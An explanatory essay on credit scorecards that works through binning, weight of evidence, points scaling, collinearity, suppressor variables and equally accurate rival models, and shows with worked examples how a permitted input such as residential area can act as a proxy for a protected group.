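# Does a transparent model form guarantee understood behaviour? Proxy discrimination in credit scorecards

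## What a credit scorecard is and what its reader can see

A credit scorecard is a table that assigns points to facts about an applicant, such as income, recent late payments, or how much of a credit limit is already in use. The lender adds up the points to get a credit score, which ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Lenders use scores to approve or refuse applications, set interest rates and credit limits, and manage existing accounts. Anyone who has the table can recompute a score with pencil and paper. People can't do this with neural networks and other complex models, because the parameters are too numerous or interact in ways too complicated to follow.

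Does someone who can read every parameter of such a system also understand its effect on the people it scores? A model has a *transparent form* if a reader can see every parameter and rework every step from input to score by hand, as with the six-row card below. *Understood behaviour* means that a reader can correctly state what the model does to each group of people a lender uses it on, and why. For example, they could say how much less often a card approves applicants under 30 than applicants over 60, and which rows of the table account for the gap.

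### From loan records to points

The builder of a scorecard first decides what counts as failure, and the card then predicts only that outcome. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, reports that a common choice is a payment at least 90 days overdue within a fixed period, but that banks differ, especially between prime and subprime lending. The chapter's text dates from 2007.

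In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two complete scorecards to examine whether such systems count as AI under European law. Their scorecards are a convenient example here. They used 150,000 public borrower records with ten inputs each, and removed the borrower's age and number of dependents on ethical grounds before fitting anything.

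Next the builder sorts each input into bins. Monthly income, for example, is split into a few ranges, with a separate bin for people whose income is missing. Poretschkin and Naeven followed the customary rules: every bin holds at least 5 percent of the records, every bin includes both defaulters and non-defaulters, and risk moves in one direction as the input rises, with exceptions for missing incomes and some zero values. An algorithm chose the bin boundaries on one card, and the researchers chose them on the other. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (Szepannek, 2020) describes the usual practice as a mix of the two, in which analysts review the automatic bins one input at a time and change the implausible ones.

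Each bin then receives a number, its weight of evidence (WoE), which compares how common the bin is among people who repaid and among people who defaulted. In the notation of *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026),

$$WoE_k = \ln\left(\frac{g_k/G}{b_k/B}\right)$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of non-defaulters and defaulters in bin $k$, and $G$ and $B$ are their totals over all bins. Poretschkin and Naeven's training sample has 105,000 records, 7,018 of them defaults. In a provisional division of income, the bin for 9,900 a month or more holds 13.7 percent of all non-defaulters and 8.7 percent of all defaulters, so its weight of evidence is ln(0.137/0.087) = 0.45. The bin for the lowest incomes comes out at −0.30. Zero marks the average risk of the population, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points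 out. (Some authors, Szepannek among them, turn the fraction upside down, so that a positive value means more risk.)

A logistic regression now gives every input a weight. With $p$ for the probability that the applicant repays, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 WoE_1 + \dots + \beta_n WoE_n$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. If we call the right side $z$, the probability of repayment is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Fitting picks the weights $\beta$ that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable.

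What remains is a change of scale, since nobody wants to explain a log-odds of 3.9 at a bank counter. The builder decides how many points should double the odds of repayment (the "points to double the odds", or PDO) and sets

$$\text{Score} = \text{Offset} + \text{Factor} \times \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{Factor} = \frac{\text{PDO}}{\ln 2}$$

The documentation of Toad, a software library for building scorecards, gives an example in which the builder wants 600 points to mean odds of 50 to 1 and the odds to double every 20 points. The factor is then 20/ln 2 = 28.85 and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.12. A score of 620 means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1. Each bin contributes Factor × $\beta$ × WoE points, rounded to a whole number, and the scorecard lists these points.

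Management sets the cut-off, the score below which the lender refuses an application; the regression does not produce it. According to the FDIC chapter, management weighs the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. It can move the cut-off later without changing any entry in the table.

### One applicant, scored by hand

The card with algorithmic bins has six inputs, an offset of 600 and a PDO of 20. Here is an invented applicant on it:

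| Input | Applicant | Points | Lowest and highest on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,200 | −3 | −5 to 6 |
| Share of card and credit-line limits in use | 62% | −12 | −28 to 27 |
| Debt payments and living costs divided by income | 0.38 | 1 | −5 to 8 |
| Times 30–59 days late in the last two years | 1 | −13 | −28 to 8 |
| Times 60–89 days late in the last two years | 0 | 3 | −24 to 3 |
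| Times 90 or more days late | 0 | 6 | −36 to 6 |
| Sum | | −18 | −126 to 58 |

With 600 as the starting total, the score is 582. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 595. The lender refuses.

From the table, a reader can calculate this applicant's score and any other applicant's, which must lie between 474 and 658. Because the score is a sum, a given move between bins changes every applicant's score by the same amount. For example, one payment 30 to 59 days late lowers the score by 21 points compared with none, which roughly halves the odds of repayment that the model assigns. If this applicant used 45 percent of the credit limits instead of 62, the score would rise by 13 points to exactly 595, enough for approval. An income of 10,500 would add only 9 points.

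The reasons for the refusal come from the same arithmetic. Compared with the best bin of each input, the applicant loses 39 points on credit use, 21 on the late payment, 9 on income and 7 on the debt ratio. US lenders must send refused applicants the principal reasons. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a review by lawyers, statisticians and industry practitioners, notes that the notice must name inputs the lender actually considered but need not explain how or why they counted. One method the rules offer for choosing the reasons compares the applicant's points on each input with an average. That average is calculated from other applicants, so the lender has to get it from outside the table.

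Readers can also catch faults this way. On this card, the bin for missing incomes earns 3 points, so our applicant would gain 6 points by leaving the income box empty. Szepannek notes that regulation may require a lender to prevent this, since withholding information should not improve a score. A reader can see the problem in the income row, whereas in a complex model someone would have to think of testing for it.

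All this assumes that the reader has the table. Credit bureaus keep most details of their scores confidential, and vendors sometimes refuse to share formulas even with the banks that buy their models, according to the FDIC chapter. A model can therefore have a transparent form that very few people can see.

### What the table leaves out

Everything certain so far concerns an applicant whose particulars the reader already has. For two groups, A and B, the difference in average score is

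$$\bar{S}_A - \bar{S}_B = \sum_{j,k} \text{points}_{jk}\,(a_{jk} - b_{jk})$$

where $a_{jk}$ and $b_{jk}$ are the shares of each group that fall in bin $k$ of input $j$. The card supplies the points, but the shares are facts about the population and appear nowhere on it. Say that 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have one payment 30 to 59 days late, and everyone else has none. That row alone then puts group B 4.2 points behind on average. In a town where the figure is 10 percent in both groups, the same row produces no gap at all. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built a scorecard by fixed rules for the sake of transparency, its staff still had to obtain the race and sex of the people in the sample from Social Security records, as the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes.

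The share of a group with each attribute determines the group's average score but not its approval rate, because the cut-off applies to each applicant's total, and so approvals also depend on how often the attributes occur together. Suppose 20 percent of a group's applicants have a late payment, which loses them 21 points, 20 percent use too much of their credit, which loses them 13 points, and the lender refuses anyone who loses more than 25 points. If the same applicants have both problems, the lender refuses 20 percent of the group. If no applicant has both, it refuses nobody, even though the group's average score is the same.

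A real change in an applicant's circumstances can move more than one row of the scorecard. A raise to 10,500 a month would also cut the applicant's debt ratio, whose denominator is income, from 0.38 to about 0.15. With both rows changed, the score would rise to 594 instead of 591, still one point short of approval. An ordinary weight of evidence compares a bin with the whole population. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead compares the applicant with people whose remaining records match. If such people default 10 percent of the time, and adding the applicant's revolving-credit data raises the estimate to 20 percent, the odds of default have risen by a factor of 2.25, and the data contribute ln 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. This number compares two estimates of risk, and does not predict what would happen if the applicant paid off a balance.

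The points already reflect some of the correlation between inputs, but a reader can't see it there. Two or more payments 30 to 59 days late have a weight of evidence of −1.895. A regression on that input alone would give it a coefficient of exactly 1, and the bin would subtract 55 points. On the card it subtracts 28, because including five other inputs in the model lowers the coefficient to about 0.5. The table doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

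The table also doesn't explain why an input predicts default. The weight of evidence comes from counting, so any regular association in the records earns points, whatever its cause. People with missing incomes defaulted 5.5 percent of the time in this sample, against 6.7 percent overall. They may be wealthy customers whom nobody asked about income, or there may be another explanation, but the entry would be 3 either way. Poretschkin and Naeven do give a rationale for each input (more income means more money available and so less risk), but such rationales justify only the expected direction of an effect, not its size.

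Their second card, which was binned by hand, shares five of its six inputs with the first, which was binned by an algorithm, but it replaces the debt ratio with the number of real-estate loans. The two perform almost identically, with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) of 0.852 for one and 0.850 for the other. Yet an applicant with two mortgages gains 3 points for them on the second card and nothing on the first. So the lender's card is one of several that would have worked about as well, and a reader who sees only that card would miss that the others may treat particular people, and perhaps particular groups, differently.

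Finally, builders learn from past customers and do not know how rejected applicants would have repaid. According to the FDIC chapter, the usual sample includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, whose outcomes the modeller has to guess by a procedure called reject inference. The applicant pool also shifts later, with a new product or an advertising campaign, and this can alter the card's effect on a group while every number in the table stays the same. Analysts watch for such shifts with the population stability index, which sums (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) over the bins. Szepannek reports a rule of thumb that a value under 0.1 indicates a stable population and one over 0.25 a changed one.

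### Groups, proxies and the law

A *protected attribute* is a trait on which the law forbids credit discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014, *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*). For example, a lender may not reject a woman because she is divorced. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may give points for it as long as applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as younger ones.

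A *group disparity* is any difference between groups in scores, approvals or prices, whatever its cause. If a lender approves 60 percent of younger applicants and 80 percent of older ones, the disparity is 20 percentage points. Analysts often express it as the adverse impact ratio, which here is the younger group's approval rate divided by the older group's, or 0.75.

Disparities can arise through a *proxy*, an input or combination of inputs that predicts the outcome at least partly because it is correlated with a protected attribute. The age of the oldest account is an easy example, since nobody aged 25 has held a credit card for 20 years. If older people default less for reasons unrelated to their long credit histories, some of the points for an old account are really points for being old. (Skanderson and Ritter, like many bank examiners, also use "proxy" for the names and addresses from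 which a tester infers an applicant's likely race. Those proxies serve to measure discrimination and need not appear in any scorecard.)

US law has addressed unequal outcomes in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute or a deliberate stand-in for one. A loan officer who helps white applicants complete their forms but doesn't help black applicants commits it, even without prejudice. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a neutral practice with unequal effects can be unlawful. An example could be a minimum-income rule that excludes more women than men. Skanderson and Ritter describe a three-step test. The complainant shows a substantial unequal effect, the lender offers a legitimate business justification, and the complainant may still win by showing that an equally effective alternative discriminates less. A disparity alone therefore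 doesn't prove that a lender broke the law. The doctrine's application to credit is now disputed, because the federal consumer-credit regulator removed it from its rules with effect from 21 July 2026 and it is unclear whether courts will agree, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

A reader of Poretschkin and Naeven's card can confirm that it has no row for race, sex or age. This rules out the crudest form of discrimination, the open use of a protected attribute in the score, but it does not rule out proxies or show the size of any disparity. Szepannek and Lübke (2021) write in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* that even a "white box" logistic regression, the same kind of model as this card, may discriminate against a group when the protected attribute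 is not among its inputs.

### Two versions of the claim

People who prefer scorecards to complex models may be relying on either of two claims. The strong claim is that anyone who can read a scorecard knows what it does to both individuals and groups, so it needs no further study. The weak claim is that a readable scorecard is easier to oversee. On this view, the scorecard still needs testing against data, but the testing should go faster, find more, or lead more directly to a remedy.

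Taken literally, the strong version fails because half the terms in the formula for the gap in average scores are missing from the card. Its defenders can reasonably reply that an experienced credit officer knows roughly who has late payments and who has short credit histories, and might fill in the missing terms well enough from memory. Whether people can do this is an empirical question. Bank examiners do not seem to count on it even for judging a model's accuracy. The FDIC chapter warns that models "are only good if users understand them completely", but still says banks should keep checking predicted defaults against actual ones.

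*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* cautiously states the weak version, that interpretable models may help with governance, documentation, and finding and correcting discrimination, because the weight on each input is visible. The case would be stronger if the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is right that complex models are probably no more accurate on the tabular data lenders use, because lenders would then lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model. But the weak version compares interpretable models with complex ones, so it needs evidence about both. An analyst can measure a disparity using only people's scores or decisions and their group membership, so this is as easy to do for a neural network as for a scorecard. If a readable table makes oversight easier, it must do so later, when someone tries to find out which input produces the disparity and what would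 happen if the lender changed it.

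## Why correlated inputs make a weight hard to interpret

An analyst looking for the row of a scorecard that produces a gap between groups would naturally start with the weights. A weight is the change in the log-odds of repayment when one input rises by one unit and all the other inputs stay the same. For example, the weight on average account age is the difference in log-odds between two applicants who differ by one unit in the average age of their accounts but match on every other input.

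When two inputs are correlated, a sample may contain few applicants who differ in one but not the other. For example, people with a very old first account usually have a high average account age too. Regression estimates each input's weight using only the part of that input that the other inputs don't predict. In a linear regression, an analyst could find the weight on average account age by predicting average account age from all the other inputs, then relating the outcome to the errors of that prediction. Logistic regression does much the same with weighted records. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the errors are tiny, and the weight depends on a few people whose accounts are unusually young or old given the rest of their file.

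### How fast the uncertainty grows

Statisticians call strong correlation among inputs *collinearity*. The variance inflation factor measures what it costs:

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

Here $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in input $j$ that the other inputs predict. The factor is the variance of the weight divided by the variance it would have if the input were uncorrelated with the rest. This variance measures how much the weight would vary if the lender repeatedly drew fresh samples and refitted the card. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

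For two inputs standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, $R^2$ is their squared correlation. A correlation of 0.95 multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10, and the standard error by 3.2. At 0.99, the variance is about 50 times as large and the standard error 7 times. With two inputs correlated at 0.95, the 2,000 good and bad accounts in the FDIC chapter's minimum sample determine each weight about as precisely as 195 would if the inputs were uncorrelated.

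*Collinearity* (Dormann, Elith and colleagues, 2012), a review written for ecologists, lists two customary warning levels, a variance inflation factor of 10 and a correlation of 0.7. The second is much stricter, because a correlation of 0.7 between two inputs only doubles the variance of their estimated weights, while a factor of 10 means a tenfold increase. In the review's simulations, the 0.7 level was the better guide to when the problem becomes serious.

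The uncertainty does not affect everything equally. If we count in units of the variance that each weight would have with uncorrelated inputs,

$$\text{Var}(w_1+w_2) = \frac{2}{1+r}, \qquad \text{Var}(w_1-w_2) = \frac{2}{1-r}$$

When the two inputs are uncorrelated, the sum and the difference of their estimated weights both have a variance of 2. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the sum falls to 1.03 and the variance of the difference rises to 40. Many people in the sample have two high values or two low ones, so the data give a precise estimate of the sum. Hardly anyone has one high value and one low value, so the data barely determine how to divide the sum between the two inputs.

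Suppose the inputs are the age of the oldest account and the average age of accounts, each with a true weight of 0.5, and that the standard error of each weight would be 0.1 without correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, the sum of the weights comes out at 1.0, give or take 0.1. The difference comes out at 0, give or take 0.63. One sample could easily produce weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the next 0.1 and 0.9. With 20 points to double the odds, as before, the two resulting cards score people like this:

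| Applicant, compared with the average | Card with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Card with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ages one standard deviation higher | +29 | +29 |
| Oldest account one standard deviation older, average age ordinary | +23 | +3 |
| Oldest account ordinary, average age one standard deviation higher | +6 | +26 |

Most applicants resemble the first row, and the cards typically disagree by only about 6 points. The cards are almost equally accurate, yet one appears to show that the oldest account matters most and the other that it hardly matters. The applicants in the lower rows are rare (about one in 600, if the inputs follow a bell curve), but for them the cards differ by 20 points, which is a doubling of the odds. If the members of some group tend to have one old account and several recent ones, the first card will treat them much better than the second, and the difference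 will barely show in the overall accuracy figures.

More data would shrink the standard errors, and a large lender may have plenty. Ten times as many accounts would offset the effect of a 0.95 correlation on those errors.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

Some weights are misleading however large the sample is. Imagine a lender that records each cardholder's balance on the statement date and their purchases that month. The balance is the debt carried over from earlier months plus the month's purchases. Suppose that only the carried-over debt predicts default, and that people who buy a lot default as often as people who buy little. The best model of risk then gives the balance a weight of +1 and purchases a weight of −1, because subtracting purchases from the balance recovers the carried-over debt.

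Statisticians call purchases a *suppressor* in this model, meaning an input that is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. The weight of −1 describes the formula correctly. At a given balance, more purchases mean less old debt and so less risk. But it would be wrong to conclude that big spenders are safer borrowers. Nor could a customer improve their score by buying more, since each purchase raises the balance by the same amount. *Feature salience* (2026) warns more generally that explanations that credit suppressors will lead people to recommend changes that cannot work.

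*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a causal explanation for the effect. Old debt and purchases are unrelated in the whole population, but both contribute to the balance. Among people with the same balance, those with more old debt must have purchased less, so holding the balance fixed creates a relation between the two, an effect epidemiologists call collider bias.

The arithmetic of the example comes from brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) considered one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best weights are again 1 and −1. They also constructed a case in which the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition they want to detect, and the second has 0.04. Together the channels reach 0.92, but only if the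 second gets twice the weight of the first. They point out that a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general rule for a simple two-input problem. If the noise in the informative input has standard deviation $s_1$, the suppressor has $s_2$, and the correlation between the two is $c$, then the best weights satisfy

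$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In one of their illustrations, $c$ is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio is −1.01, so the input that carries no information gets slightly more weight than the one that carries all of it. They then applied popular explanation methods to the same model, including SHAP and LIME, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. All three assigned importance to the suppressor. Analysts use these methods on complex models, so a lender can't avoid the problem by switching to a neural network and explaining it afterwards.

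For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the cardholder example, purchases then get exactly zero, because they are unrelated to the old debt that the model recovers. Wilming and colleagues confirm that this and a few other methods work in their problem, and note that these methods all use the correlations in the data as well as the model. Someone who has only the scorecard can't calculate any of them.

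*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming et al., 2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can use sex to subtract the difference and so diagnose the disease better. The paper concludes that such cases refute the widely held view that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, because the weights still show how the model turns inputs into a score. They don't show who is risky and why, though people tend to ask both questions together. Wilming and colleagues also concede that real suppressors are seldom perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and it is then unclear how much importance they should be given.

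The usual way of building scorecards gives some protection. An input that is unrelated to default on its own has a weight of evidence of zero in every bin, so it adds no points whatever its weight. The lender also loses any accuracy the input could have added. But an input with even a weak relation to default can enter the card and work mainly by cancelling noise in other inputs. Its weight may then be surprisingly large or have the wrong sign.

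### Many cards that fit equally well

A builder with dozens of candidate inputs can choose among many different scorecards. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gives the example of choosing the best five inputs out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and many of the resulting equations will typically come within 1 percent of the lowest error. He called this the Rashomon effect. His three sample equations have almost no inputs in common. He also warned that the common practice of cutting a logistic regression from, say, 15 inputs to 4 makes the result unstable, because a slight change in the data can lead to a different four.

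Correlated inputs often produce rival models that fit nearly as well as each other, since one input can often replace another. *FasterRisk* (2022), a method for building short tables of points, finds such rivals by replacing one input in a good table with each of the others in turn and keeping every version whose fit stays within a set tolerance. Near-ties seem to be normal on public credit data. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) reports the Rashomon ratio, the share of candidate models that perform nearly as well as the best, for nine such datasets. The ratio was at least 0.45 on all nine and was 1 on four of them.

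The effect on applicants depends on whether the rival models also make different predictions, which they can. If two models each misclassify 10 percent of people, they can disagree about up to 20 percent, since their mistakes need not overlap. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, measured how much room this leaves for differences between groups. Using records of credit card customers in Taiwan, they found the lowest possible error for points tables with at most 15 non-zero weights. They then searched for the tables with the most extreme differences between groups among those whose error exceeded this minimum by at most 1 percent of the gap between it and the error of a rule that predicts the more common outcome for everyone.

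At one extreme, the table predicted default for women 16 percentage points more often than for men, and at the other, 6 points less often. The size of this range calls for some caution because the figures are averages over five training samples of only 500 people each, and they varied a good deal between samples. The researchers also calculated them on the same people they used to fit the tables. Sex was one of the available inputs, which a US lender could not use. Still, every table was readable, and the lender could not have told from good accuracy alone which kind it had. Lawyers and regulators have become interested in such searches as a way to find less discriminatory models.

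The best evidence on the other side comes from criminal justice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 scoring systems to predict which prisoners in Catalonia would return to prison. The systems had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, but their weights differed widely. Two systems picked at random still agreed on 91 percent of predictions, and nearly 70 percent of the people in the test data got the same prediction from all 78. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that requiring every weight to point in the expected direction, and keeping only systems with small gaps between groups, helped the systems agree. Lenders' scorecards may agree less if their builders select for accuracy alone.

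Even so, for about 30 percent of those people the prediction depended on which system the authorities adopted. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that disagreement is greatest near the cut-off and disproportionately affects members of minority groups. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a bank will find it harder to justify the model that refused an applicant if an equally accurate one would have approved the loan.

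Models that rely on different inputs can also make the same predictions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study of two credit-scoring models whose predictions matched for everyone in the data. Gender influenced the decisions of one, while the other relied on inputs such as income and tax history. Someone reading the weights would object to the first and accept the second, although choosing one over the other would not have changed the prediction for anyone in the data. The difference could matter legally, and in practice once the applicants change, but measuring group disparities on that data would not reveal it.

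### What builders do about unstable weights

The simplest remedy is to keep only one of any two inputs correlated above 0.7. This makes the remaining weight stable, and in the simulations by Dormann and colleagues it was among the methods that predicted best. But the remaining weight then includes most of the dropped input's effect. If the age of the oldest account and the average account age each have a true weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.95, dropping the average raises the weight on the oldest account to about 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.98. A reader would think the oldest account matters about twice as much as it does. Dormann and colleagues advise renaming the remaining input to show that it represents a cluster, which scorecards don't ordinarily do. The dropped input might also be one that the reader would have recognised as a proxy for a protected attribute.

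Builders also restrict the signs and sizes of weights. When inputs enter as weights of evidence, all their weights should be positive, because the bins already encode the direction of risk. *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020) observes that collinearity can make some weights negative, so it bounds them during fitting. *Holistic Generalized Linear Models* (2022) describes a milder constraint that keeps correlated inputs in the model but gives the same sign to the weights of strongly positively correlated inputs and opposite signs to those of strongly negatively correlated ones. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, uses similar constraints in a practice called score engineering. According to *A Quadratic Programming Solution to the FICO Credit Scoring Problem* (2020), these include inequalities that govern the pattern of the points, upper and lower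 limits on their size, and equations that link some of them. A pattern constraint might, for example, require each extra late payment to lower the score by at least as many points as the one before.

Such rules prevent absurd entries and make it easier to explain a refusal. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021), which deals with clinical predictions, adds that they can improve the fit if the assumption behind them is correct. But the finished table looks sensible because the builder made it so, and a reader cannot tell from the expected signs whether the data support them.

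A constraint can also remove a useful weight. In the cardholder example, if the builder forbids points for heavy spending, purchases drop out and the scorecard has to rely on the balance alone. If old debt and purchases vary equally, the best weight on the balance falls from 1 to 0.5, and each extra purchase now raises the predicted risk. Customers who put their groceries on a credit card and pay in full each month lose points, although they default no more than anyone else. If one group does this more than another, the constrained scorecard gives that group lower scores despite no difference in risk.

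The third common remedy is a ridge penalty. The builder adds to the fitting criterion a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that large weights have to earn their place. For two standardised inputs with correlation $r$ and a penalty of strength $k$, the fitted sum and difference shrink by the factors

$$\frac{1+r}{1+r+k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-r}{1-r+k}$$

With $r$ = 0.95 and $k$ = 0.05, the sum of the two weights shrinks by only 2.5 percent, while their difference halves and the variance of that difference falls from 40 units to 10. This repair is efficient because it acts almost entirely on the difference, which the data failed to determine. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the earlier example become 0.64 and 0.34.

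However, the penalty pulls the weights together whether or not the inputs are equally important. If the oldest account had a true weight of 1 and average age had a true weight of 0, ridge regression would give average estimates of 0.74 and 0.24. The second estimate would be fairly stable across samples, so a reader might mistake it for evidence that average age matters.

No remedy can identify which of two correlated inputs is responsible. Dormann and colleagues say that this takes outside information, such as knowledge of how the inputs arise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) similarly recommends that people who want to understand how the data arose use causal inference, and importance measures that don't depend on one model, rather than the coefficients of a linear model.

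### When prediction suffers too

A lender that only wants to predict defaults doesn't need to know which input accounts for a prediction, as long as new applicants resemble the old ones. Dormann and colleagues agree that a model with collinear inputs predicts reliably within the range of its data, provided the correlations stay the same.

A simulation study tested how well models predict when the correlations between their inputs change. It generated 4,000 datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 21 inputs, mostly in correlated clusters, and fitted models by 23 methods. Each model then had to predict new cases in which the correlations were the same, somewhat stronger, somewhat weaker, weaker only at high values, or absent. Most methods predicted well when the correlations stayed the same, and modest shifts did little harm. When the correlations weakened only at high values or disappeared, errors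 rose substantially, especially where the original collinearity had been strongest. Ridge regression and dropping inputs did comparatively well, but every method got worse. The same mechanism applies to predicting loan defaults, but the sizes of the errors don't carry over, because the simulations imitated ecological data with a continuous outcome.

In credit, the lender's own decisions can cause such a change. Suppose the lender with the two account-age scorecards starts advertising extra credit cards to people who have banked for decades. Many of the new applicants have a very old first account and several new ones, so the correlation between the two ages falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The typical disagreement between the scorecards rises from 6 points to 20. At most one scorecard can be right about these people, and the old data gave almost no indication of which one.

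The usual monitoring could miss a collapse in the correlation between the two account ages, because the population stability index for each would be zero if its own distribution stayed the same. The analyst would have to compare the correlations themselves to catch the change, and compare them separately for each group to see whom it affects.

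## How a permitted input comes to stand in for race, sex or age

When a builder drops one of two correlated inputs, the weight on the other takes on part of the dropped input's effect. Something similar happens with race and sex, which a US lender must leave out of its scorecard. If members of one group default more often than other people with the same recorded inputs, the weight on any input more common in that group will include some of the difference. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias.

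For one input and one omitted attribute, the formula is

$$w = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

Here $w$ is the weight a regression gives the input when it omits the attribute. The input's own effect, $\beta$, is the weight it would have if the regression included the attribute. The effect of the omitted attribute is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the attribute's slope on the input, or how much more common the group becomes when the input rises by one unit. The product $\gamma\delta$ is the proxy effect. It is zero if group membership adds nothing to the prediction among people with the same input, or if the group is equally common at every value of the input. With several inputs, $\delta$ is the slope among people who match on all the other inputs, so adding or removing one row of a scorecard can change the proxy effects of the other rows.

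"Effect" here means a difference in default rates, not that belonging to a group makes anyone default. Members of the group may have smaller savings, less secure jobs or fewer relatives who could lend them money, and the lender records none of this.

The formula is exact for a linear regression that predicts the probability of default. It is only approximate for the logistic regressions behind most scorecards, partly because leaving a predictor out of a logistic regression changes the weights on the others even when it is uncorrelated with them.

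### One scorecard, two possible worlds

Suppose 1,000 borrowers belong in equal numbers to group 1 and group 0. In group 1, 80 percent live in area X, and in group 0, 20 percent do. A borrower's true risk of default is

$$0.10 + 0.05 \times (\text{lives in X}) + 0.10 \times (\text{belongs to group 1})$$

The lender records the area but not the group. Area X contains 400 members of group 1, whose default risk is 0.25, and 100 members of group 0, whose risk is 0.15. That makes 115 expected defaults among 500 people, an average risk of 0.23. Elsewhere, 100 members of group 1 have a risk of 0.20 and 400 members of group 0 have a risk of 0.10. That makes 60 expected defaults among 500 people, an average risk of 0.12. The lender's model therefore predicts a risk of 0.12 and adds 0.11 for people in area X.

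The formula gives the same answer. Group 1 makes up 80 percent of area X and 20 percent of the rest, so $\delta$ is 0.6, and 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.11. Of the 11 percentage points that the model adds for living in X, 5 come from the area and 6 are proxy effect.

In another hypothetical world, group membership makes no difference, and living in X itself adds 0.11 to a baseline risk of 0.12. The lender would again expect 115 defaults in X and 60 elsewhere, and would fit the same model. We can call this the area-only world and the original one the mixed world.

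| Borrowers | Number | True risk, mixed world | True risk, area-only world | Fitted risk in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, area X | 400 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Group 0, area X | 100 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Group 0, elsewhere | 400 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the mixed world, the model overstates the risk of group 0 members in X by 8 percentage points, because most of their neighbours belong to group 1. It understates the risk of group 1 members outside X by the same amount. A lender that refuses anyone with a fitted risk above 0.18 would therefore turn away the group 0 members in X, whose true risk is 0.15, and lend to the group 1 members outside X, whose true risk is 0.20.

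On a scorecard where 20 points double the odds, living in X would lower an applicant's score by 23 points. In the mixed world, comparing people within the same group would justify a deduction of only 13 points in group 0 and 8 in group 1. But the card deducts 23 points in either world, and adding a million records with the same columns would not change that. Collinearity is a different problem, because a larger sample eventually separates the weights.

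The group disparity doesn't distinguish the two worlds either, because in both the lender approves 20 percent of group 1 and 80 percent of group 0, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. To tell the worlds apart, an analyst would need default records by group within each area. In the mixed world, 25 percent of group 1 and 15 percent of group 0 default in X, while in the area-only world both groups default at 23 percent. US lenders seldom have such records outside mortgage lending. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex, except in voluntary self-tests that few carry out.

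Leaving out group membership reduces the disparity in the mixed world but leaves most of it in place. If the lender used group membership as well as area, it would approve all of group 0 and refuse all of group 1 at the same cut-off. Without group membership, it approves 100 members of group 1. Computer scientists call the policy of leaving out the group "fairness through unawareness". *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports the criticism that this policy may make predictions worse for every group.

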